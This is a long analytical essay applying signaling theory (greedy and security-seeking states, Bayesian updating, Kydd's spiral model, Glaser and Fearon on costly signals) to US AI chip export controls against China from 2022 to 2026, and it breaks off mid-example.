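# Costly signals and technology denial: what chip export controls tell a rival about intent

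## Greedy and security-seeking states, costly signals, and the chip controls

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a licence from their government before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and much of the equipment for making them, out of China. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips working together, and American firms, especially Nvidia, design the best ones.

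The chip controls affect both China's stock of computing power and what Chinese leaders believe about the United States. International relations scholars study the second kind of effect through the theory of signaling and reassurance, which concerns how one state can learn another's aims from its conduct when nearly every government describes its own aims as peaceful.

The chip controls do not show Beijing whether the United States is a security-seeking state or a greedy one, because both would refuse to sell. A security-seeking United States would withhold the chips because it expects them to end up in Chinese weapons programmes, and would gladly sell them if it could be sure they would not. A greedy one would withhold them to stay ahead of China, even if China could never harm it. Beijing has to guess which it faces, and the guess matters because Chinese restraint might reassure a security-seeking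 state but would be wasted on a greedy one.

### Types and the security dilemma

Political scientists call a state's underlying aims its type. A state knows its own type, but other states must infer it. Here the United States is the sender, whose action needs interpreting, and China is the receiver, which interprets it.

A security-seeking state wants to be safe, while a greedy state would exploit or dominate its rival even if it were already safe. "Greedy" is a technical term and covers ambitions that the state itself may think noble. If each state can either cooperate or grab for advantage, the security seeker ranks mutual cooperation first and grabbing while its rival cooperates second. The greedy state reverses that order. Neither wants to cooperate while the other grabs.

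That last preference makes the types hard to tell apart. A security seeker that thinks its rival is probably greedy has good reason not to cooperate, since cooperating would expose it to the outcome it likes least. Scholars therefore divide security seekers into the fearful, who think their rival is probably greedy, and the trusting, who do not. A fearful security seeker has the same aims as a trusting one but may behave just like a greedy state. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two American political scientists, did much to standardize these terms. The categories simplify real governments, in which one official may fear Chinese missiles while another wants American primacy for its own sake, and both may sign the same memorandum.

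The distinction builds on the security dilemma, John Herz's 1950 name for the problem that the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Two states that both want only security can fall into it. If each reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds to them, suspicion grows on both sides in what theorists call a spiral. Reassurance is the attempt to prevent or stop a spiral by convincing the rival, through actions, that the two states' aims are compatible.

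A request between neighbours has most of the same structure. A woman's roof leaks, and she asks the man next door to lend her his long ladder. He refuses. He may be nervous because the ladder would also reach his own upstairs windows, or he may hope the roof will get so bad that she sells him the house cheaply. If he would refuse in either case, the two kinds of neighbour pool, meaning that they act alike and she can't tell which one she has. But if a neighbour who doesn't want the house would lend the ladder, because he has known her for years and trusts her, and one who wants it would still refuse, the two kinds separate. She can then infer from a refusal that he wants the house. The same refusal is informative in the second case because an innocent neighbour would be less nervous about lending the ladder.

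Most real conduct falls between full pooling and full separation. One type takes the action more often than the other, so the receiver learns a little.

### Signals and indices

An action informs when one type would find it more expensive than another. Theorists call it a costly signal. Lending the ladder is one: it costs the covetous neighbour his chance at the house and costs the trusting neighbour almost nothing, so the woman can take some comfort from it. The expense alone does no work. A gesture that costs both types the same, however much that is, leaves her where she started. (James Fearon later sorted costly signals by whether the sender pays at once or only if it breaks its word.)

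Robert Jervis had drawn a related distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals, in Jervis's sense, are statements or actions whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or a promise not to invade an island. A deceiver can issue them about as easily as an honest government can, so they do not prove their own truth. Indices are conduct that the observer believes is tied to the actor's real aims or capacities, and is therefore hard for a deceiver to produce, such as maintaining a navy without landing craft. Later theorists use "signal" more broadly, and their "costly signal" is closer to Jervis's index. Jervis also warned that a government that knows which indices its rivals watch will try to manipulate them.

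The statements that accompany an export control are signals, because an ambitious government would also say that its control is narrow and aimed only at military uses. The control itself looks more like an index, because it stops shipments and costs American companies sales. But it shows only that Washington will accept those losses to keep the chips from China, and a frightened government and an ambitious one might both do that. Whether the control is also an index of aims depends on how likely the receiver thinks it is that a government with other aims would have held back.

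### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. If Beijing thinks there is one chance in four that the United States is greedy, its odds of greed are 1 to 3. The rule is then:

odds of greed after the action = odds of greed before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the action is from a greedy state than from a security-seeking one. In symbols, with G for greedy, S for security-seeking and D for denial:

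P(G | D) / P(S | D) = [P(G) / P(S)] × [P(D | G) / P(D | S)]

Suppose Beijing initially sees a 25% chance that the United States is greedy, and that a greedy United States would certainly refuse to sell chips. If Beijing thinks only one in five security-seeking American governments would be fearful enough to refuse too, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. A refusal then moves the odds of greed from 1:3 to 5:3, which raises the probability from 25% to about 63%. If Beijing thinks four in five security-seeking governments would refuse, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises only to about 29%. If it thinks all of them would refuse, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

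In the last case, Beijing learns nothing about American intent from the refusal to sell, even though refusing is an unfriendly act. Suppose there are 100 possible Americas, 25 greedy and 75 security-seeking, and 80% of each kind refuse to sell chips. When Beijing learns of the refusal, it can rule out every America that would have sold, which removes 5 greedy ones and 15 security-seeking ones. That leaves 20 and 60, still a ratio of one to three. Beijing's estimate of the chance that America is greedy therefore stays at 25%, even if the refusal hurts China a great deal.

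The probabilities in the formula are the receiver's. An American official may know that fear drove a decision, but Beijing's conclusion depends on how likely Beijing thinks a fearful America was to take it. When a policy unfolds over years, the formula multiplies the ratios for successive actions, but each ratio has to take the earlier actions as given. If any government that bans a product will later close the gaps in the ban, whatever its type, then closing them has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to what the ban already revealed. Ten refusals may therefore provide no more evidence than the first alone. Relaxing the controls is also evidence, and lowers the odds of greed if a security seeker was more likely than a greedy state to relax them.

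### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It announced the first package on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Exporters needed a licence to send China high-performance computing chips, computers containing them, or any controlled item bound for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply plants in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set thresholds. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse unless the applicant overcomes a strong bias against approval. Those for multinationals' plants in China were reviewed case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such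 plants make advanced chips. BIS justified the controls by saying that China used these goods to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses.

The October 2022 test for a restricted chip combined its processing performance with how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia soon sold China versions of its chips with slower links. On 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS dropped the data-exchange test. A chip was now restricted if it met either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, and exporters had to notify the government before shipping certain chips just below the line. BIS exempted chips for consumer applications. It extended the presumption of denial to all 22 countries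 under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, including China, or in Macau now needed a licence wherever it took delivery. BIS also added chipmaking tools to the control list.

BIS announced the next large package on 2 December 2024 in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*. The package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS also added 140 names, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. It claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools bound for China if they contained any American-origin chips. Its stated objectives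 were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare and to impair China's development of its own chip industry.

Six weeks later the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips to any user in any country, with exceptions for destinations and buyers that raised few concerns. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but only for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS argued that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the existing controls. Exporters were due to comply by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial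 Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and demoted dozens of countries to "second-tier status". On the same day BIS warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese models.

The withdrawal stayed informal for a year and a half. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that no replacement rule appeared, and that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress.

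Meanwhile, the policy on individual chips had changed direction twice. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fit under the October 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the government now required a licence for the chip indefinitely, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement for the government to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

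The H200 decision became a regulation on 15 January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to users in China and Macau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Several conditions apply:

- The exporter must certify that American customers will suffer no delay and that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from them.
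- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips and for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies at sites outside China. Such a company could therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Johor. BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and wrote that the conditions should keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

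The next two steps concerned the overseas sites. BIS issued the first, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), on Sunday 31 May 2026, though news reports often date it to June. Exporters had asked whether dropping the Diffusion Rule had also freed them to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS answered that it had not, because the licence requirement for those subsidiaries dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed. It also told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using chips already in place. China's Ministry of Commerce objected, though trade lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the guidance clarified an old restriction more than it created a new one.

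Under the guidance, a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. On 16 November 2026 the department filed an interim final rule to restrict this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. (An executive order has changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in American regulations.) An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Officials will review applications case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems like those of online shops and social media companies, because the department considers them a lesser threat.

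Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over a data centre or a set of linked ones. An H200 rates just under 16,000 by Nvidia's published specifications, so about 760 of these chips would reach the threshold.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but it exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. It makes it harder for chip designers in restricted places to show a foreign factory that their designs fall outside the controls, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, because such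 models could support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

In September 2025 the department also extended its restrictions on certain listed organisations to their affiliates, but it suspended the change for a year in November 2025, after Washington and Beijing agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Comments on the remote-access rule close on 19 January, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

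## The case that broad denial rationally raises suspicion

A Chinese leader could rationally conclude from the chip controls that the United States is probably greedy. This is the strongest version of the view that broad denial raises suspicion, and it requires only Bayes' rule and a belief about how frightened American leaders are. The argument grew out of the study of arms races and is easier to follow with warships than with chips.

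### The spiral model and the naval race

Jervis set out the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) to explain how suspicion grows between two states that want only security. In an arms race, each state takes the other's new weapons as a sign that the other is more dangerous than it had thought, and arms in response.

Jervis attributed much of the spiral to psychological bias, but later writers asked how much of it would remain if leaders reasoned well. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals that stem from the security dilemma from those that stem from misperception. In a security-dilemma spiral, a state takes steps for its own safety and realises that they also threaten others. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* likewise treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's model.

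The classic case is the Anglo-German naval race. Germany already had the most powerful army in Europe when it began building a battle fleet to rival Britain's in 1898. Germans could describe the fleet as protection for their trade, but Britain had a small army and imported much of its food, so the fleet looked to the British like preparation for a blockade or an invasion. Britain built more ships in response. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary at the time, later argued that each side had seen the other's arms purchases as hostile, which intensified the race. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) includes his account in a survey of how imperfect information causes conflict.

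Kydd, in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), uses the Anglo-German naval race to illustrate a formal version of the spiral. He recalls that in a 1907 interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, the Kaiser claimed to have supplied Britain's winning strategy in the Boer War and said that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. The claims were preposterous and made relations worse. Kydd also cites historical work on the "Copenhagen complex", the German fear that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, much as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. A British minister who knew that the government planned no such attack would have found it hard to believe that fear was driving the German programme.

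The British may have been right to be suspicious. Kydd notes that many historians find aggressive motives among the continental powers before 1914, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that leaders of the period saw arms buildups as opportunities as well as threats. If so, the race is a doubtful example of two states with no aggressive aims becoming enemies by mistake. It still shows how a government can rationally infer ambition from a buildup.

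### Kydd's model of the spiral

Kydd asked when a rational state would become more afraid on seeing its rival arm. Two security seekers can't alarm each other by arming if every type of state arms, or if only greedy states do. A spiral between them therefore requires that only some security seekers arm, and in Kydd's model those are the more fearful ones.

The game has two states and runs as follows.

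1. Chance makes each state greedy or security-seeking. Each state knows only its own type.
2. Each state privately gathers intelligence on the other. The report comes back as "greedy" or "security-seeking" and is wrong with some probability e, which is less than one half. A bad report leaves the state fearful and a good one leaves it trusting. Neither state knows which report the other received.
3. Each state chooses whether to build weapons. Building costs money and improves its chances in a war.
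4. Each state sees what the other did, revises its beliefs, and decides whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, so even a security seeker may attack if it is afraid enough of being attacked.

So neither state knows what the other wants or whether the other fears it.

In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium that produces spirals, trusting security seekers refrain from building, while fearful security seekers and greedy states build. A state that sees its rival build can therefore rule out that the rival is a trusting security seeker. Greedy states make up a larger share of the remaining possibilities, so the observer's fear rises. Kydd's main result is that escalation provokes fear among perfectly rational states. Suspicion can also fall in this equilibrium, because a state that refrains from building shows that it is a trusting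 security seeker.

In another equilibrium, even fearful security seekers refrain, accepting the danger of falling behind a greedy rival to prove that they are not greedy themselves. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would suffer heavily from arms racing and war, are especially likely to refrain as a signal of benign intentions. The intuition is that such states have much to lose from a race and little chance of winning one. He adds that a concession must carry moderate military risk to persuade anyone, because a greedy state would copy a trivial concession and a security seeker would find a very large one too dangerous.

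Given the intelligence reports in the second step, a rival's buildup alarms harmless states most, and they infer the danger soundly from what they know about themselves. A security-seeking state knows that its rival's intelligence is usually right, so it expects the rival to trust it and puts the chance that the rival is afraid at only e. If the rival builds anyway, greed looks like a likely explanation. A greedy state expects its rival to have found it out, so it puts the chance that the rival is afraid at 1 − e and is not surprised when the rival builds.

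In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that spirals between two security seekers probably make up a small share of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. If he is right, it is reasonable for a state to suspect a hostile rival of greed. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where two sides interact repeatedly and neither knows how the other perceived its last move, conflict between states that would both prefer peace can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions become very rare.

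### The same logic applied to chips

To apply the argument to the chip controls, let refusing to sell take the place of building. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose Beijing starts with a 0.3 probability that the United States is greedy. Suppose also that a greedy United States would always deny China the chips, and that a trusting, security-seeking one never would. Let f be the share of security-seeking Americas that are fearful, in Beijing's estimation. Fearful ones deny, so f is also the probability that a security seeker denies. Bayes' rule then gives:

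probability of greed after denial = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

The table works this out for 100 possible Americas, of which 30 are greedy and 70 are security-seeking.

| f | Greedy Americas that deny | Security-seeking Americas that deny | Probability of greed after denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 7 | 0.81 |

The rows differ only in Beijing's estimate of American fear, which is enough to move its conclusion from no change to a strong belief that the United States is greedy. The third row applies if Beijing believes that American fear of Chinese AI weapons is a pretext, which is at least what China says in public. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that, after the remote-access rule of November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of having "overstretched the concept of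 national security".

The value of f might come from the intelligence reports Kydd describes. If American intelligence errs one time in ten, a China that wants only security will expect a security-seeking America to be afraid of it one time in ten. After denial, its estimate that America is greedy rises from 0.30 to 0.81, as in the bottom row. A greedy China will expect that fear nine times in ten, so its estimate rises only to 0.32. By this reasoning, denial raises suspicion most in a China that wants only security, which is the kind Washington would have least reason to alienate.

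A fairly small rise in suspicion can be enough to change behaviour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a simple security dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to a security seeker and mutual hostility is worth 0. Being hostile while the other side cooperates is worth g, which is less than 1, and cooperating while the other side is hostile costs l. If both sides move at once, a security seeker can afford to cooperate only while its estimate of the rival's greed is at or below

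(1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the cutoff is one third. If Beijing's initial suspicion is 0.30, it is just below the cutoff, and denial pushes it over unless Beijing thinks there is at least an 86% chance that a security-seeking America would be fearful. In this game, one suspicious state is enough to ruin cooperation for both, because a trusting rival that foresees hostility will respond in kind. Washington would then interpret China's behaviour using the same formula.

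The formula also covers mistakes about what the other side did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use an expression of the same form, but replace f with the chance that a rival misperceives a peaceful act as hostile. Export rules are technical enough to cause such mistakes, and China's objection to the May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries may reflect one. If Beijing recognises that it may be mistaking a clarification for a new restriction, it should draw a weaker conclusion from the guidance.

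Two of the assumptions behind the table are too simple, and both exaggerate the rise in suspicion. Some trusting American governments would deny chips for reasons unrelated to their own safety. BIS cited human rights abuses in 2022, and a government could object to those without expecting China to attack anyone. If a fifth of trusting governments would deny chips on such grounds, the figure in the bottom row falls from 0.81 to 0.60. A greedy government might also sell chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. If a fifth of greedy governments would do that, the figure falls again, to 0.55. Suspicion still rises well above 0.30, but a single refusal is no longer close to conclusive.

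### How far denying chips resembles building ships

In Kydd's model, holding back a rival's strength with export controls is little different from adding to one's own by building a navy, because building matters through its effect on who would win a war, which depends on both sides' strength. American officials have also described their aim in relative terms. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the earlier policy was a sliding scale, which meant staying a set distance ahead. A fearful government and a greedy one would both like a bigger lead, so the fact that denial holds China back does not favour either explanation.

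Broad denial does rule out some innocent explanations. A state can trust one neighbour and still build a fleet because it fears another, and the Kaiser offered this kind of explanation, however implausibly, when he cited Japan. A control aimed at China can't be explained that way. Suppose half of all trusting states would build a navy for reasons unconnected with the observer. With f at 0.1, seeing the navy raises the probability of greed only to 0.44, compared with 0.81 for an action that no trusting state would take. In this respect denial is stronger evidence of greed than arming is, provided that Beijing thinks American fear is rare. If Beijing thinks every security-seeking America is afraid, the lack of another explanation makes no difference, because fear of China would already explain the action.

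An opposing effect could make denial weaker evidence of greed. Withholding chips does not give the United States more ships or missiles with which to attack, so a security seeker that wants protection but worries about provoking a war may prefer denial to arming. More security seekers would then deny than arm. Which effect is larger depends on how many trusting states would have armed against some other country, and nobody has measured that for the United States and China.

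Denial may also be the cheaper option for a government, since exporters bear most of the immediate cost. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* cites an American business group's estimate that losing the Chinese market completely would cut US companies' sales by $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. The controls are much narrower than that, and the research firm Rhodium Group put the loss for makers of chipmaking equipment at between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion in annual sales. A large economy can absorb losses of that size, so a government may not need to be very frightened before it chooses denial.

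The case for suspicion is weaker under Kydd's own result about weakness and high costs, because the United States is strong and the cost of denial is moderate. The United States' failure to hold back is therefore less surprising in a security seeker, and reveals less about intent, than the same failure by a small country that had to strain its budget.

Unlike a rival's navy in peacetime, the controls also affect civilian life, because the chips that could help design a missile also run medical research and online shops. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) expect that the November rule could disrupt China's supply of AI chips in the short term. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) contrasts two readings of the first controls. One analyst argued in 2022 that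 Washington had designed them to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, insisted in April 2023 that they were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation.

Denial that harms China's civilian economy is stronger evidence that America is greedy, because a security seeker has to be more frightened to want that harm. A security seeker that fears particular Chinese weapons would prefer to block the weapons and keep the trade. It would want to slow China's whole economy only if it believed that China is greedy and that any Chinese wealth will eventually become power. Governments do sometimes believe this about a rival, and *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) lists economic policies that weaken the adversary among the standard prescriptions for dealing with a greedy state. But Beijing may well think a security-seeking America is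 less likely to be this frightened than to withhold military technology. If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a security-seeking America would withhold military technology, and only a 25% chance that it would both do that and accept broad civilian damage, then the probability that America is greedy is 0.46 after military denial and 0.63 after broad denial.

That step is weaker if the sender can't separate civilian from military use. Kot argues that since the 1990s the United States had generally approved exports for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly help the Chinese military. As the Chinese state, private companies and the armed forces drew closer together, American officials found the distinction harder to maintain and began restricting exports to the whole country. A government in that position harms civilians because it sees no way to restrict only military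 use.

This worry has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and its partners tried to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how two companies, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery. Milling machines have many civilian uses, but Soviet shipyards used these to make quieter submarine propellers. So a Chinese analyst should treat civilian harm as evidence of greed mainly where Washington could have spared civilians at little risk and chose not to. The exemption for shopping and social media recommender systems in the November rule is slight evidence against greed, since a government bent on holding back China's economy would have had less reason to grant it.

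The controls have grown through repeated additions, much as arsenals grow in an arms race. Washington added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Many of the later additions were for helping Russia get round export controls, so they partly reflect a separate dispute. CSIS takes the growth as a sign that Washington increasingly saw large parts of Chinese industry as untrustworthy. In the model, a government that distrusts its rival is fearful. If Beijing reads the listings as CSIS does, it should raise both its count of hostile acts and its estimate of f. The first change would raise its estimate of American greed, and the second would lower it.

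The argument depends on f being well below 1, which game theory does not guarantee. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, two players almost certainly both prefer that neither arms, but each has a small chance of being a kind that always arms. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which that small chance makes an arms race certain. Players who were already close to arming do so as a precaution, which gives slightly calmer players a reason to arm, and the fear spreads until everyone has armed. An observer who sees a rival arm under those conditions learns nothing about its aims.

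## The case that denial reveals little because a frightened state would also deny

Many defenders of the chip controls think that any American government that took the Chinese military seriously would refuse to sell China the best AI chips. On that view, f in the earlier formula is close to 1, where f is the share of security-seeking Americas that Beijing expects to be frightened enough to deny. In the earlier example where f is 0.9, a refusal raises Beijing's estimate that America is greedy only from 0.30 to about 0.32.

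### Why a cautious state would withhold the best chips

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues for denying China advanced AI because China wants to use it to modernise its military. A government could accept that argument without wanting to dominate anyone.

Gregory Allen, an adviser at the think tank CSIS who used to work on AI at the Defense Department, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee. Critics of the controls say that sales to China would pay for American research and weaken China's will to build its own chips. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) applied their reasoning to nuclear submarines, which nobody thinks the United States is foolish to refuse to sell to China. If America offered them, China would buy them, copy them as fast as possible and keep funding its own shipyards,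 because it would never expect the sales to last.

Allen was arguing about whether the controls work, but his example also helps explain signaling. Beijing learns nothing about American greed from the refusal to sell submarines, because America would refuse whatever its motives. Chips are a harder case because they have many civilian uses, and a trusting America might well sell them. The United States sold China its leading AI chips until 2022.

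Allen answers that China's leaders also treat chips as a strategic technology, as their spending and espionage show. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects AI to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If American leaders believe that, more of the security seekers among them will be afraid to sell, and f rises. A greedy America would also have more reason to refuse, but it was already likely to refuse. Allen values the controls partly because they preserve America's lead in computing, which either type would want.

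Defenders can also point out that two administrations from different parties have withheld the most powerful chips, even though the second relaxed the rules for weaker ones. The refusal evidently doesn't depend on one president's temperament. But this doesn't show that fear is the motive, because the two parties could just as easily share an ambition.

A more general argument comes from structural realism, the school that explains states' behaviour by their need to survive without a world government. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, which nearly always makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, competition reveals little about a great power's aims. But a state can compete without refusing to sell chips, for example by building more data centres of its own, so his argument alone doesn't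 show that f is close to 1.

Security seekers would also have less reason to keep selling if the sales produced no goodwill or restraint. FDD notes that Beijing has financed its chip industry through a national investment fund since 2014, before the American chip controls, and Allen thinks no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its drive for self-reliance. But he accepts that American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 strengthened Chinese leaders' desire for domestic suppliers. Refusing to sell therefore seems to have intensified a drive that continued sales might not have stopped.

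### The official rationale

American officials described their fears in detail in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule. They wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve its military logistics and its autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. They said China was also using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. They cited an April 2021 American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

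The Bureau also explained in the rule why a fear of weapons led to controls on civilian customers. Older restrictions on Americans helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if they knew the purpose of their help. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, made that purpose harder to know. The Bureau therefore required a licence for help with advanced chipmaking even when the American supplier couldn't determine the exact use.

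An ambitious government could have published the same text, but Beijing can check parts of it. The Bureau mentions four Chinese organisations that it listed in 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive activities, and others that it listed later for military ties. Chinese leaders know what those organisations do, and if the allegations are true, they know that an American government with competent intelligence has something to fear. Otherwise, they have to decide whether Washington was mistaken or lying.

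Other parts of the text are less specific. The Bureau wrote that China's ability to make these advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests. It gave military reasons, but a government that wanted to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers would have reached the same conclusion.

### States that are both greedy and afraid

The earlier calculations treated only security seekers as fearful. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, treats greed and insecurity as separate traits that vary by degree, so a state may be greedy, insecure, both or neither. Glaser argues that Jervis's models overlooked some of these types, most importantly the state that is both.

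If greed and fear are separate features, denial may reveal nothing about greed. Suppose that only fear leads to denial, and that a greedy America that felt safe would rather sell the chips for profit. Out of 100 possible Americas, 30 are greedy, and one in ten of each kind is afraid. Then 3 greedy Americas and 7 others deny, so denial shows that America is afraid but leaves the probability of greed at 0.30. In the earlier case, where every greedy America denied, the same rate of fear raised that probability to 0.81.

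That assumption is extreme, because a greedy state that feels safe may still want to hold its rival back. If half of such states would deny technology, the probability that a state that denies it is greedy rises to 0.70. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a greedy and confident America would rather sell chips to China or weaken it.

Mixed motives also make sincere fear less reassuring. Glaser notes that a state bad at evaluating its own policies might justify greedy actions as self-defence and come to believe it. The state might also fail to notice that its greed provoked the alliances it now fears. If Chinese spies obtained private American memoranda expressing real alarm, Beijing could conclude that the United States was afraid, but not that it was harmless.

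Glaser says a rival should judge whether a competitive policy is a reaction to insecurity by asking if the state needed the policy to be safe. A rival that understands military requirements is more likely to see malign aims in offensive weapons the state did not need. But the state may have acquired even those weapons for other reasons, such as domestic politics or wanting something to trade away in arms control.

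In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser lists several reasons why a pure security seeker might buy offensive weapons, including to keep a promise to defend allies or to retake lost territory. The United States has allies in Asia, so it can plausibly say it needs to limit Chinese military power for reasons other than conquest. Glaser adds that a security seeker facing a greedy rival would see value in expanding if that made it safer. Its preferences would then resemble a greedy state's, although some game theorists object to letting preferences change with the opponent.

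Jervis observed that states often can't infer a rival's motives from its weapons, and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls assuming the worst logically flawed, because a state that has learned nothing new should keep its earlier estimate. If f is close to 1, a Chinese analyst makes the same mistake by concluding that the controls come from ambition just because they could.

### Fearon's two kinds of costly signal

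People often read the controls as hostile because the United States gave up a great deal of revenue to impose them. The best-known theory of such sacrifices comes from Fearon (1997), who asked in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* how leaders can convince other states that they care enough about something to act on it.

Fearon distinguishes two methods. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalties their own public will impose if they fail to honour a threat or commitment. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Reiter (2025) writes in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the economist Thomas Schelling had proposed tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to defend distant interests believable.

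Fearon analysed a game for each method. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how they differ. A government holds an island that a rival might demand. Half of such governments are committed and value the island at 10, and the other half are uncommitted and value it at 4. Fighting would keep the island but bring losses of 6, so a committed government would fight and an uncommitted one would give way. The rival can't tell them apart. Nine rivals in ten challenge only a government they expect to give way, and the tenth always challenges.

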